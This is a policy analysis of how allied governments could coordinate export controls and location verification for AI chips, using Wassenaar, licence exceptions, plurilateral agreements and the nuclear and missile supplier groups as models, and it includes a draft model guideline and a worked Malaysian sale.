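Russia has not blocked every change to the controls. In 2022 the members agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the entries on high-performance computers. In 2023 they added controls on equipment used to make certain electronic components. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the controls on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also removed controls on some temperature sensors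 and underwater cameras and lights that they no longer considered militarily important. The statement does not mention AI chips or location verification.

Those results suggest that the arrangement can still maintain its lists but struggles with the technologies that governments argue about most. Russia has an obvious reason to oppose new entries on advanced chips and quantum computers, since its adversaries would use those entries to justify refusing sales to Russian buyers, but it has less to gain from opposing entries on parachutes.

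The members cannot easily remove Russia. CSIS points out that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that expelling Russia would require Russia's own vote. Some officials have therefore discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would go ahead without Russia.

The United States has also weakened the arrangement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its employees' travel to Wassenaar meetings and their contact with foreign governments. BIS can hardly persuade 41 other governments to accept a complicated chip standard without sending people to explain it.

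South Korea has chaired the plenary since January 1, 2026, and the Netherlands chairs the Experts Group. Two of the allied chip-producing states therefore hold the posts that matter most for a list proposal. The chairs can organize discussions and suggest compromises, but they cannot overrule an objection. The 2026 plenary was due to meet in Vienna in December, and the arrangement had apparently not published any results by December 7.

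### Can a control list reward a location check?

Even without Russia's veto, Wassenaar would be an odd fit for location verification. Its lists cover which goods governments should control, not what manufacturers must build into them. If the members listed AI chips, the Netherlands could still require location pings in its export licences while Mexico required no location checks.

States can, however, use a list to reward a feature by exempting products that have it. Wassenaar already exempts some thermal cameras in passenger cars. Among other conditions, the camera must have a built-in mechanism, closer to a kill switch than to a ping, that stops it from working when someone removes it from the car.

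The same approach would work much less well for AI chips. Wassenaar's lists do not target particular states, so an exemption applies to an item wherever it is going. If the members listed AI chips but exempted those with location verification, the list would not require a licence to sell an exempt chip to China, and the United States would have to keep a separate national control to prevent the sale. The exemption would also remove the licence a government could use to require the buyer to keep location verification switched on. Location verification depends on repeated queries from a landmark server, whereas a car camera can lock itself without outside help.

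Location verification fits better into Wassenaar's guidance on licensing. In 2007 the members agreed on optional steps for controlling how buyers use dual-use goods, including licence conditions, technical security measures against diversion, and checks by governments or exporters after delivery. The members could add pings as another example without changing the lists, but they would still need consensus, and the guidance is not binding. The 2007 text says that checks after delivery are voluntary and unenforceable, so they can only provide information for future licence decisions.

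The Chip Security Act's aims would be a harder problem for Wassenaar than its technology. The bill is meant to detect chips smuggled to countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, which is a Wassenaar member. Other members would be asking Russia to approve a method for detecting chips that had reached Russia, and they would be doing so through an organization whose founding text says it targets no state. A neutral standard for measuring location might avoid that contradiction, but Russia would know how other members intended to use it.

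### What Wassenaar still provides

SIPRI's researchers defend the arrangement as a place where governments can work out how a control should be worded, even if they cannot all adopt it. The EU's entry for AI chips, for example, rests partly on commitments that EU states made as Wassenaar members. Russia's veto kept some proposals off the Wassenaar list, but other governments could still use the technical work behind them.

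Without common wording, allies can treat the same chip differently, as the American and European lists already do with Nvidia's A100. Chip security rules could diverge in the same way if the United States counted a chip as missing after a day without a reply and Japan waited a month. Wassenaar's experts could at least agree on how to measure a delay or describe a secure key, and leave each government to decide what happens after a failed check.

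The lists also influence countries that have no vote on them. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called the lists "a public good" and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside it. CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the non-members that adopt similar controls. Singapore matters more to chip smuggling than many members, so a text that it would copy voluntarily could be more useful than one more country's formal agreement.

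SIPRI's researchers warn that controls aimed at particular countries, adopted outside the multilateral groups, weaken trust in export controls generally. They suggest bringing China closer to those groups, for example by reviewing its old application to join Wassenaar. This might help with goods that China also wants to keep from terrorists or unstable regions, but it would not help with location verification on AI chips, because China would gain a veto over a measure designed mainly to keep those chips out of China.

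In technical talks on location checks, engineers would also have to discuss how a smuggler might copy a chip's key, fake a reply or disable the software. Russian officials sit in the same meetings, which makes this a risk that talks on lasers mostly do not carry. The allied states would probably want to have that discussion elsewhere.

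## Agreements among a smaller group of willing states

Governments that cannot get a control through Wassenaar can agree on it among themselves, which diplomats call a plurilateral arrangement. The United States and its allies have done this since 2023, mostly for chipmaking machines and quantum computers. In some cases, each government has adopted a similar control at home. The United States has also rewarded countries whose controls match its own. Several proposals would create a permanent body. None of these arrangements covers location verification yet.

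### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines

In late January 2023, after talks in Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, as the United States had done the previous October. The three governments never published a text. Each changed its own rules on its own schedule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to advanced Chinese chip factories |
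| January 2023 | The three governments reach their understanding |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of machine |
| September 1, 2023 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States announces controls on two older ASML models |
| September 7, 2024 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for those two models |

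Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light, which is less precise than EUV, and focus it through a thin layer of water. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes the agreement as a ban on the most advanced of these machines. But both allies formally adopted licence requirements, so they could still approve a sale.

Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. According to Chinese customs data, imports of chipmaking equipment rose to nearly $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because Chinese chipmakers were building new factories, but the timing suggests many buyers were trying to beat the deadline. Just Security adds that Chinese companies bought older immersion machines and used them for multi-patterning, which means printing one fine layer in several passes. This let them make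 more advanced chips than the machines could print in a single pass.

The allied rules were also narrower than the American ones. The United States controlled machines by what the buyer would do with them, so an American company needed a licence to supply almost anything for advanced chip production in China. CSIS found that allied controls of this kind mostly cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses. Japanese law would generally let a Japanese company sell an advanced Chinese factory a cleaning tool that was not among the 23 listed types, while an American competitor would need a licence. The allies also had no public restrictions on named Chinese chip companies.

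The secrecy helped the two governments politically by letting them present their rules as national decisions that named no country. But it also made the understanding hard to enforce, because outsiders could not compare the promises with the results. An understanding on location verification would need at least a shared start date, or smugglers could buy chips in whichever country acted last.

### A reward for matching controls

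The United States created a more formal arrangement through a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued on September 6. It placed new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, advanced transistor technology and metal 3D printers. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, or IEC, for countries that control the same items. A country qualifies for one item at a time:

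1. BIS requires a licence to export the item to any country.
2. An ally adds the item to its own control list.
3. BIS checks whether the ally's technical definition is equivalent and "substantially" aligned with the American one.
4. If so, BIS adds the ally to a public table beside that item.
5. Companies can then ship the item to that country, within it, or from there to another eligible country without an individual American licence.

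The process can be quick. Japan's new controls on quantum computers took effect on September 8, according to CSIS, and BIS made Japan eligible for them on September 17.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), as revised on December 2, lists 14 foreign countries and 26 categories of goods, software and technology. The Netherlands qualifies for all 26. Japan qualifies for 14, three of them only in part, while South Korea and Taiwan qualify for none. A few of the categories show how this works:

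| Item | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Electron microscopes for chipmaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Very low-temperature cooling systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metal 3D printers | Yes | No | No | No |

An American company could therefore send a quantum computer to Tokyo without a licence, but would need one for the cooling system. The table does not include AI chips.

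The reward for joining the list is modest, mainly a saving in paperwork and time. Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea would have to adopt similar controls to join, but that the effect on its companies would be limited because BIS planned to approve most applications for exports there anyway.

South Korea still moved in that direction. In December 2024, its trade ministry announced plans to control 21 more types of advanced goods and technology, including quantum computers, as Asia Business Daily also reported. The licence exception may have encouraged this, but South Korea was also under other American pressure. Four days before the announcement, BIS had left South Korea out of its exemption for chipmaking equipment.

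### How the same AI-chip entry spread

The EU and several other governments have since gone further by adding AI chips to their own lists. The EU's list of November 2025 includes the items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar, which range from quantum computers and lithography equipment to AI chips and the computers that contain them (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025). The EU gave these entries codes in a new "500 series" so that exporters could distinguish them from items agreed at Wassenaar and the other multilateral groups.

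Before that, France, Germany, the Netherlands and other member states had their own lists, which differed in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. A company could move an item from an EU country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Commission called this "forum shopping". The common list closed that gap for these items once all 27 member states had agreed to add them.

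Other countries followed. Britain was due to adopt similar entries on December 16, 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. South Korea proposed to do the same in July 2026, and BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) says the ministry expected the change to take effect on September 1. South Korea already controlled AI chips, but only if they met two tests:

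- a total processing performance of at least 6,000
- a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second

South Korea's July proposal would drop the test for data transfer, leaving a control with the same performance threshold and code (3A501.a.16) as the EU's. This would close a loophole that lets designers escape the control by slowing the connections between chips without slowing the chips' own computation. Nvidia sold China such chips, including the H800, until the United States closed the same loophole in October 2023. If South Korea's change took effect on schedule, it came almost three years later.

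The proposal also suggests that South Korea has found a way to join controls agreed by a smaller group of states, despite its restrictive export-control law. The law firm BKL says the revised list reflects both the international regimes and "comparable multilateral cooperation". That phrase closely matches wording South Korea added to the law in 2024, which apparently allows this.

The new entries give allies a common definition of an AI chip, which a rule on location verification would need, but they do not require any security feature. The South Korean proposal also adds to the main regulation a duty that exporters previously accepted by signing a form. An exporter that comes to doubt who has its goods or how they are being used, even after the sale, must stop exporting to that customer and consult the authorities. South Korea could treat a failed location check as grounds for such doubt,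 though officials would need to say so in guidance.

### Proposals for a permanent body

Matching lists can still diverge as chips change, and nobody is required to keep them consistent. Four proposals or initiatives would bring allied governments together more regularly.

| | Members | What members must do | Status in early December 2026 | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wassenaar minus one" | Up to 41 Wassenaar members, without Russia | Nothing agreed | An idea, partly put into practice through national lists | Not mentioned |
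| New COCOM | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Adopt shared controls, first on chipmaking machines | A proposal by outside writers | Not mentioned |
| STRIDE Act | Countries with major chip industries | Protect chip technology to American satisfaction or risk penalties | A bill that has passed a House committee | Not mentioned, but covers checks on end users |
| Pax Silica | United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others | Cooperate under a non-binding declaration | In operation | Apparently not mentioned |

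#### "Wassenaar minus one"

American and EU officials discussed "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, according to CSIS. The phrase can mean either expelling Russia or going ahead without it. Expulsion is practically impossible, and CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could drive away other members too. It reports that experts see more promise in the American licence exception, which already works as an informal regime. By that standard, the other members have achieved part of "Wassenaar minus one" without founding a new institution.

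In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry proposed working on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar. Their cooperation may be more valuable for location verification than another meeting of chip producers, since smugglers have used Singapore and Malaysia as transit points.

#### A new COCOM

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of six governments, including all five chip-producing states. The six would begin with common controls on chipmaking machines and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. Membership would be voluntary, but the United States could use the MATCH Act to pressure allies that stayed out.

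The proposal's advantage is its narrow membership, which includes Taiwan and leaves out Russia. Its weakness is that today's allies do not fully agree about China, whereas the old COCOM's members mostly agreed on the threat. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of controls that explicitly target China, and it would be hard to disguise that a chips-only body led by Washington was aimed at China.

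#### The STRIDE Act

Huizenga, who sponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced the *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in November 2025. The bill would direct the Secretary of State to seek common controls on chipmaking equipment, materials, design tools and servicing. Its aims also include joint monitoring and shared information about "end-user verification". The bill does not mention location checks, but negotiators could include them under these aims.

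The original text has a procedure for countries that do too little:

1. The Secretary of State finds that a country's measures are not enough to "fully prevent" transfers to countries of concern.
2. The Secretary explains the shortcomings and asks Commerce to convene a senior interagency board, which has 21 days to agree on a plan.
3. The Secretary recommends how to extend the foreign direct product rule to that country's chip technology, and which of its companies or research institutions to put on the Entity List.

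The standard in the first step is unreasonably high. Even the United States has not fully prevented transfers, as the smuggling cases in California show, so a Secretary of State could find almost any ally deficient. The recommendations would not take effect automatically, so the penalties are less certain than those in the MATCH Act.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the STRIDE Act and approved it 44–0 on April 22, 2026, according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*. After the vote, Just Security described the bill as the "carrots" to the MATCH Act's "sticks", so the committee may have softened STRIDE's penalties. STRIDE was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to add to the defence bill by early December.

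#### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first signatories, and the United Arab Emirates joined soon after. The Netherlands followed in June 2026. Taiwan took part in the first meeting as a guest but did not sign the declaration.

The Pax Silica declaration calls for protecting sensitive technology but has no common control list, deadline or penalty, so it is a weak tool for imposing a chip rule. Pax Silica is still a fairly good place to discuss one, because it brings producers together with countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which would have to accept the checks on their own territory.

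### Equivalence for location verification

The licence exception is the most useful model here because it lets each ally keep its own law. A version for chip security would exempt accelerators in a qualifying country from the American security requirement if they met that country's rule.

BIS would need a different test of equivalence for location rules. Officials can compare two technical definitions of a quantum computer to see whether they cover the same machines, but two location rules can look similar on paper and work very differently. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act offers a possible standard, because it accepts any mechanism that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Commerce could decide that compliance with a particular Dutch or Japanese rule met this standard.

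One measure of a rule's effect is how long a missing chip goes unnoticed. If a smuggler is equally likely to remove a rack at any time between two regular checks, then:

average delay = time between checks ÷ 2

Inspectors who came once every twelve months would discover a missing chip six months after its loss, on average. A weekly ping would cut the delay to three and a half days, plus the time needed to rule out a fault. BIS could accept inspections instead of pings, but it would have difficulty calling annual inspections equivalent. BIS would also want to know whether officials followed up on missing chips.

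Letting countries qualify item by item would suit their different roles. Taiwan could qualify by checking that every accelerator leaves its factories with a working key, and the Netherlands by monitoring chips in its data centres and attaching conditions to their resale. BIS would not have to wait for either to build a complete system.

Under the current licence exception, BIS alone decides which countries qualify. This is quick, but an ally could change its law and later lose the benefit if BIS removed it. Allies would have more reason to take part if BIS published its criteria, explained any refusal and gave several months' notice before removing a country.

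An ally would mainly gain control, because its own officials would run the checks and handle the first inquiries. The Dutch government similarly regained licensing decisions when it put ASML's older machines on its own control list. BIS could also reward allies commercially by giving their cloud companies the exemption that American ones already have in countries such as Malaysia.

### Negotiators, retaliation and Taiwan

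The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have enough experienced people to do this work. The 2024 controls followed what BIS called "extensive discussions with international partners". CSIS reports that BIS has since lost many staff, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The STRIDE Act would give the State Department a larger role, but CSIS doubts that State has the technical expertise to recommend foreign direct product rules. An equivalence table requires less diplomacy than a treaty, but one that covers location verification would require engineers who could test an ally's system.

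Fear of Chinese retaliation is a more serious obstacle for the allies. CSIS reports that as the Netherlands moved closer to the American position on chipmaking equipment, China's ambassador there, Tan Jian, warned that "China won't just swallow this". In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. CSIS says China's response disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. Mariani points out in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that China aimed those controls at the United States, but they hurt European importers too.

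Just Security argues that common controls would protect allied companies. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid companies from obeying foreign laws that reach improperly beyond their own borders. If the Netherlands adopted its own control, ASML would be obeying Dutch law and China could not use that power. The legal point is good, but the protection is limited because Tan made his threat over a Dutch decision, and China has other ways to retaliate, including the supply-chain regulations it also issued in April.

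Location verification would probably provoke China less than a ban on machines, because it would not stop any lawful sale to a Chinese company. A Dutch rule about chips in Dutch data centres would also be hard to portray as an attack on Chinese industry. Beijing might still object, since its regulator has already complained about tracking features in Nvidia's chips.

Taiwan's status causes fewer problems in these arrangements than in Wassenaar. The American licence exception lists "destinations" and is part of US law, so Taiwan could qualify without signing anything with the other countries. Taiwan can also make commitments directly to Washington. Just Security says a US–Taiwan trade agreement offers Taiwan better access to the American market and obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export controls. A similar clause could cover location verification. Japan and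 the Netherlands could then recognize Taiwanese checks in practice without deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

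## Nuclear and missile supplier groups as a model for AI chips

Control lists and licence exceptions determine which goods need permission to cross a border. Two older groups of exporting states also agree on what a buyer must accept before any of them makes a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which covers nuclear fuel, reactors and related plants, calls such a requirement a condition of supply. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, drones and their parts. Conditions of supply suit location verification because a chip has to keep responding to pings long after the sale.

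### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 member governments, according to its own history (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members, but Taiwan is not.

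The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines build on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states may export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. These are the accounts, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The treaty applies the same rule to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing such material, but doesn't define that equipment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) records that a separate group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, therefore wrote a "trigger list" in 1974. Exporting an item on the list triggers the safeguards requirement. The NSG keeps a slightly different list.

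Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), a sale to a country without nuclear weapons normally has these conditions:

1. The buyer's government formally promises not to use the item for a nuclear explosive, and agrees with the supplier on how to protect it from theft.
2. The buyer's country has an IAEA agreement in force that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.
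3. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the buyer work out checks of their own. A buyer that refuses them should return the items if the supplier asks.
4. The buyer may pass an item on only if the next recipient gives the same promises. For the most sensitive items, such as plants that enrich uranium, the original supplier must also consent.

The second condition, which dates from 1992, applies to new sales and requires safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities. Before then, a country could buy a reactor and accept inspections there while running a secret or home-built plant that no inspector saw.

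In the same year the NSG added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, after Iraq used unlisted equipment in a secret weapons programme. Members also began to tell each other when they refused a sale. If Japan refuses to sell a machine tool to a suspicious buyer, Germany should not approve the same sale without first consulting Japan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this a "no undercut" policy. Germany could still approve the sale, but it would have to explain its decision beforehand, whereas Wassenaar asks members only to report such a sale afterwards.

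The guidelines also cover product design. Under them, suppliers should encourage designers to make safeguards easier to apply at nuclear plants. Suppliers should also try to design enrichment plants that cannot enrich uranium beyond 20 percent, well below the level weapons normally use. The first provision is a fair precedent for building a location check into a chip. The second is closer to a geofence, since it limits what the owner can do with the product.

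### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It sorts items into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, together with their main subsystems. Category II includes smaller systems and a wide range of parts and materials.

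Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I sales, whatever the buyer wants the item for. They rarely approve such a sale, and only after the buyer's government has given binding promises. They never sell factories for making Category I items. They judge most Category II sales case by case. If an item could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must promise not to modify, copy or resell it without the supplier's consent.

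The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no inspectors. For a Category I sale, the exporting government takes responsibility for making sure the buyer uses the item only as stated. The MTCR is therefore a weaker model of verification than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but perhaps a more realistic one for chips, which have no international inspectorate either.

A country can also follow the MTCR's rules without joining. Since 2014 the regime has formally recognized such "adherents" and offered them briefings on changes to its control lists and meetings with its chair, according to Brockmann and Héau. The MTCR recognizes only four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Israel follows the guidelines but is not one of the four. Since there are so few adherents, the briefings are probably not much of a reward, though some countries copy the control lists into their own law without declaring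 adherence.

### Proposals to condition chip sales

With a plain control list, the government makes its main decision before the goods leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that US chip controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. A condition of supply would fill that gap by requiring the buyer to agree to continuing checks.

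The most developed proposal comes from Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. He would build it in four phases:

1. Each chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
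2. Auditors check the registry at random, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
3. Chips must have security hardware, which could include location verification.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agreement.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three, and the companies are concentrated in the five chip-producing states. This is a strong argument for a small group. His view that most assessments find diversion "relatively small and insignificant" is harder to defend now, given Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China, but that smuggling strengthens the case for his registry.

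Other writers have used the nuclear comparison more loosely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the NSG as a precedent for AI chip controls, and O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, borrows from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. A commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology expresses doubt that the United States would gain enough from sharing its best AI technology, and raises the question of how the country would choose whom to invite. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a multilateral council that would set chip thresholds and decide how many chips each class of buyer could have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, with a draft treaty that would require owners to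 switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify.

The United States has considered setting conditions on its own. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported a draft rule that would have required American approval for nearly all accelerator exports. BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Another option, described in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, is to relax export rules for chips with built-in security features so that designers compete to add them.

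*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to such schemes than technology, and that chip companies would rather follow one multilateral standard than several national ones. That seems right for Nvidia, which would otherwise have to satisfy different rules in each of its markets.

### A model guideline for chip suppliers

A guideline for the five chip-producing states could borrow from both groups:

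1. These guidelines cover data-centre AI chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more, and computers that contain them. They do not apply to a buyer whose purchases from all members, including those of related companies, add up to less than 1 million in a calendar year.
2. A member approves a sale only if the chips can answer timed messages from a landmark server, and the buyer agrees to keep them answering for as long as it owns them. Inspections may replace the messages at a site with no outside connection.
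3. The buyer's government promises to let an agreed inspector look for any chip that has been silent for 14 days.
4. The buyer may resell chips, or move them to another country, only with the consent of the state where their designer is based. The new owner and its government must accept the same conditions.
5. A member that refuses a sale tells the others within 30 days. For three years, no member approves essentially the same sale without first consulting the one that refused.
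6. If a buyer breaks these conditions, members suspend sales to it and meet within a month to agree on a response.
7. Any other state may declare that it follows these guidelines. Owners may then move chips between such states without asking for consent, provided the chips keep answering.
8. Members accept the same conditions for the chips they import.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains why the first clause has to do two jobs. An agreement needs a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and it must also say which types of chip count towards it. The figure of 6,000 comes from the EU's list, which South Korea is copying. The annual minimum follows the nuclear trigger list, which ignores small amounts such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium per recipient country per year. For chips, it works out at:

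1,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 63 H100s

A smuggler who wanted 10,000 H100s without triggering the guidelines would need about 160 apparently unrelated buyers. Setting up that many shell companies would be difficult, but not impossible over several years.

The seventh clause is meant to give states that adhere a benefit beyond a briefing. It has a precedent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, which ask suppliers to keep a right of consent over resales only when the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines. They also ask the buyer to state where it will use the goods, which for AI chips an hourly location ping would check.

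The United States would probably object most to the eighth clause, because it would require even accelerators shipped from Taiwan to Ohio to respond to pings. Allied governments would find the other clauses easier to defend at home if they also applied to Americans.

### A sale to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 10,000 H100s, with a total processing performance of 158 million, far above the minimum. Before the first shipment, Malaysia's government gives its promise about inspections, which also covers later sales. BIS checks whether another member has refused this buyer. If South Korea had refused it six months earlier because it could not identify the company's owners, BIS would have to hear South Korea's reasons before approving the sale.

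After the chips leave Taiwan, they start responding to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. At the fault rates assumed for the Rotterdam data centre, about 200 would stop responding each month, and around ten of those would still be unresponsive after a week. Malaysian officials could handle that number. Two years later, the company wants to sell 2,000 chips to a firm in Thailand. It needs American consent, and the Thai government must make the same promise, unless both countries have adopted the guidelines.

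BIS can already refuse the sale. The guideline would add a standing promise from Malaysia's government to admit inspectors, and would make it harder for a South Korean or Japanese supplier to serve a buyer that BIS had turned down. The guideline is weakest on recovering diverted chips. A nuclear supplier can ask for its equipment back, but accelerators that have reached Shenzhen cannot be recovered. The members could only stop selling to the buyer, which would not deter a shell company.

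Malaysia might not want to sign an agreement on AI chips. Swiss officials visited in May 2023 on the fourth official mission there for the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Malaysia is still not on the regime's list of adherents. But in July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips, so it already has a legal basis for controlling resales. It also has more to gain from AI chips than from missile parts.

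### A supplier outside the group

If the Malaysian company dislikes the conditions, it might turn to a designer in a country that has not joined, such as France. Taiwan could still apply the guideline if TSMC made that designer's chips.

The group could not cover Huawei. To match 10,000 H100s, the Malaysian company would need about 20,000 Ascend 950s, a little over 1 percent of what Huawei will make this year, so Huawei could fill the order. A group meant only to stop diversion could largely ignore such a sale. Belfield's agreement has the wider aim of keeping dangerous AI from being trained without regulatory oversight. Each Huawei sale would put more chips outside that oversight, and buyers could threaten to buy from Huawei to get weaker conditions.

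### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NSG could demand IAEA safeguards because the agency had existed since 1957 and the treaty since 1970. Chip suppliers would have to create both the checks and the duty to accept them. The model guideline would not need an international agency at first, because a certified company could run the landmark servers and inspectors could visit with the host's permission. But it could not copy the 1992 rule, because checking every accelerator in Malaysia would mean finding older chips, Huawei's chips and any that arrived illegally, and nobody has a complete count of those. A new agency would also take time. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement.

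The NPT also offers buyers something in return by recognizing their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under the NSG's guidelines, suppliers should help them get nuclear material for that purpose. The model guideline offers buyers only the chance to buy chips, which many of them can already do.

Chips also far outnumber reactors. About 440 power reactors operate worldwide, while Nvidia will ship about 6 million chips this year, or nearly 700 an hour. Governments cannot exchange letters over each sale, so under the model each country makes one promise and automatic checks cover the rest.

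Chips also become obsolete much faster than reactors. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because a stockpile of the latest chips is soon outdated and the buyer will need the suppliers again. That gives a cloud company that wants to stay in business a good reason to comply. But the threshold for controlling chips also becomes outdated. The NSG took from 2010 to 2013 to review its lists fully, and made 54 amendments. Chip designers would have replaced their products at least once in that time. A chip group would need to revise its threshold every year, and if it required unanimity, as the NSG does, one member could hold up the revision.

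The biggest difference is political. The Soviet Union helped found the NSG, and China joined in 2004, because the existing nuclear powers all had reasons to keep the weapon from spreading further. An AI chip group would leave out China, the main supplier outside the five states, and would exist largely to keep chips from it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that on-chip controls would give adversaries another reason to build their own computing systems. That added incentive would probably change little in China, which is already replacing Nvidia as fast as it can. It may matter more in countries that have not chosen a side, and an openly anti-Chinese group would make it awkward to start any verification that China was later meant to join.

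### Exceptions and charges of a cartel

India, whose nuclear explosion had led to the NSG's creation, became the group's hardest case. It has never joined the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so the 1992 rule barred most nuclear sales to it. In 2005 the United States agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 the NSG made an exception. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Members could then sell to the safeguarded plants.

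Under the exception, inspectors gained access to more Indian plants, but it also showed that a country important enough to Washington could get the main condition of supply waived. A chip group would also be tempted to waive its conditions for a large buyer such as the United Arab Emirates, where two local companies already receive American chips without a licence for each sale.

A second gap in the guidelines is that the 1992 rule doesn't apply to agreements a member made before it joined. China has used this exemption to keep building reactors in Pakistan, though other members dispute that its earlier agreement covered the later reactors. A chip group that exempted existing contracts could similarly leave years of sales outside its requirements, so it would do better to apply them to every shipment after a single start date.

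Members of the MTCR have loosened their rules without asking the others. In July 2020 the United States decided to treat some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ford (2020), the State Department official in charge of the subject, defended this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. In January 2025 President Biden gave officials more flexibility to approve Category I exports to certain partners, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* reports. A presumption that each member interprets for itself gives the others little assurance, even though there were good arguments for letting allies buy drones.

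Both groups also include Russia and decide by consensus. In 2022 and 2023, neither could agree on a public statement after its annual meeting, according to Brockmann and Héau. The NSG did agree on one in 2025, and both groups have continued to make small changes to their lists.

Countries outside these groups have long complained that the suppliers in them use security as an excuse to hold back technology. China, though a member of the NSG, has made a similar case at the United Nations about export-control groups, and several developing countries have supported it. The NSG rejects the complaint, saying that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties. That account does not count buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Still, the NSG is not a true cartel, because it neither restricts supply nor fixes prices.

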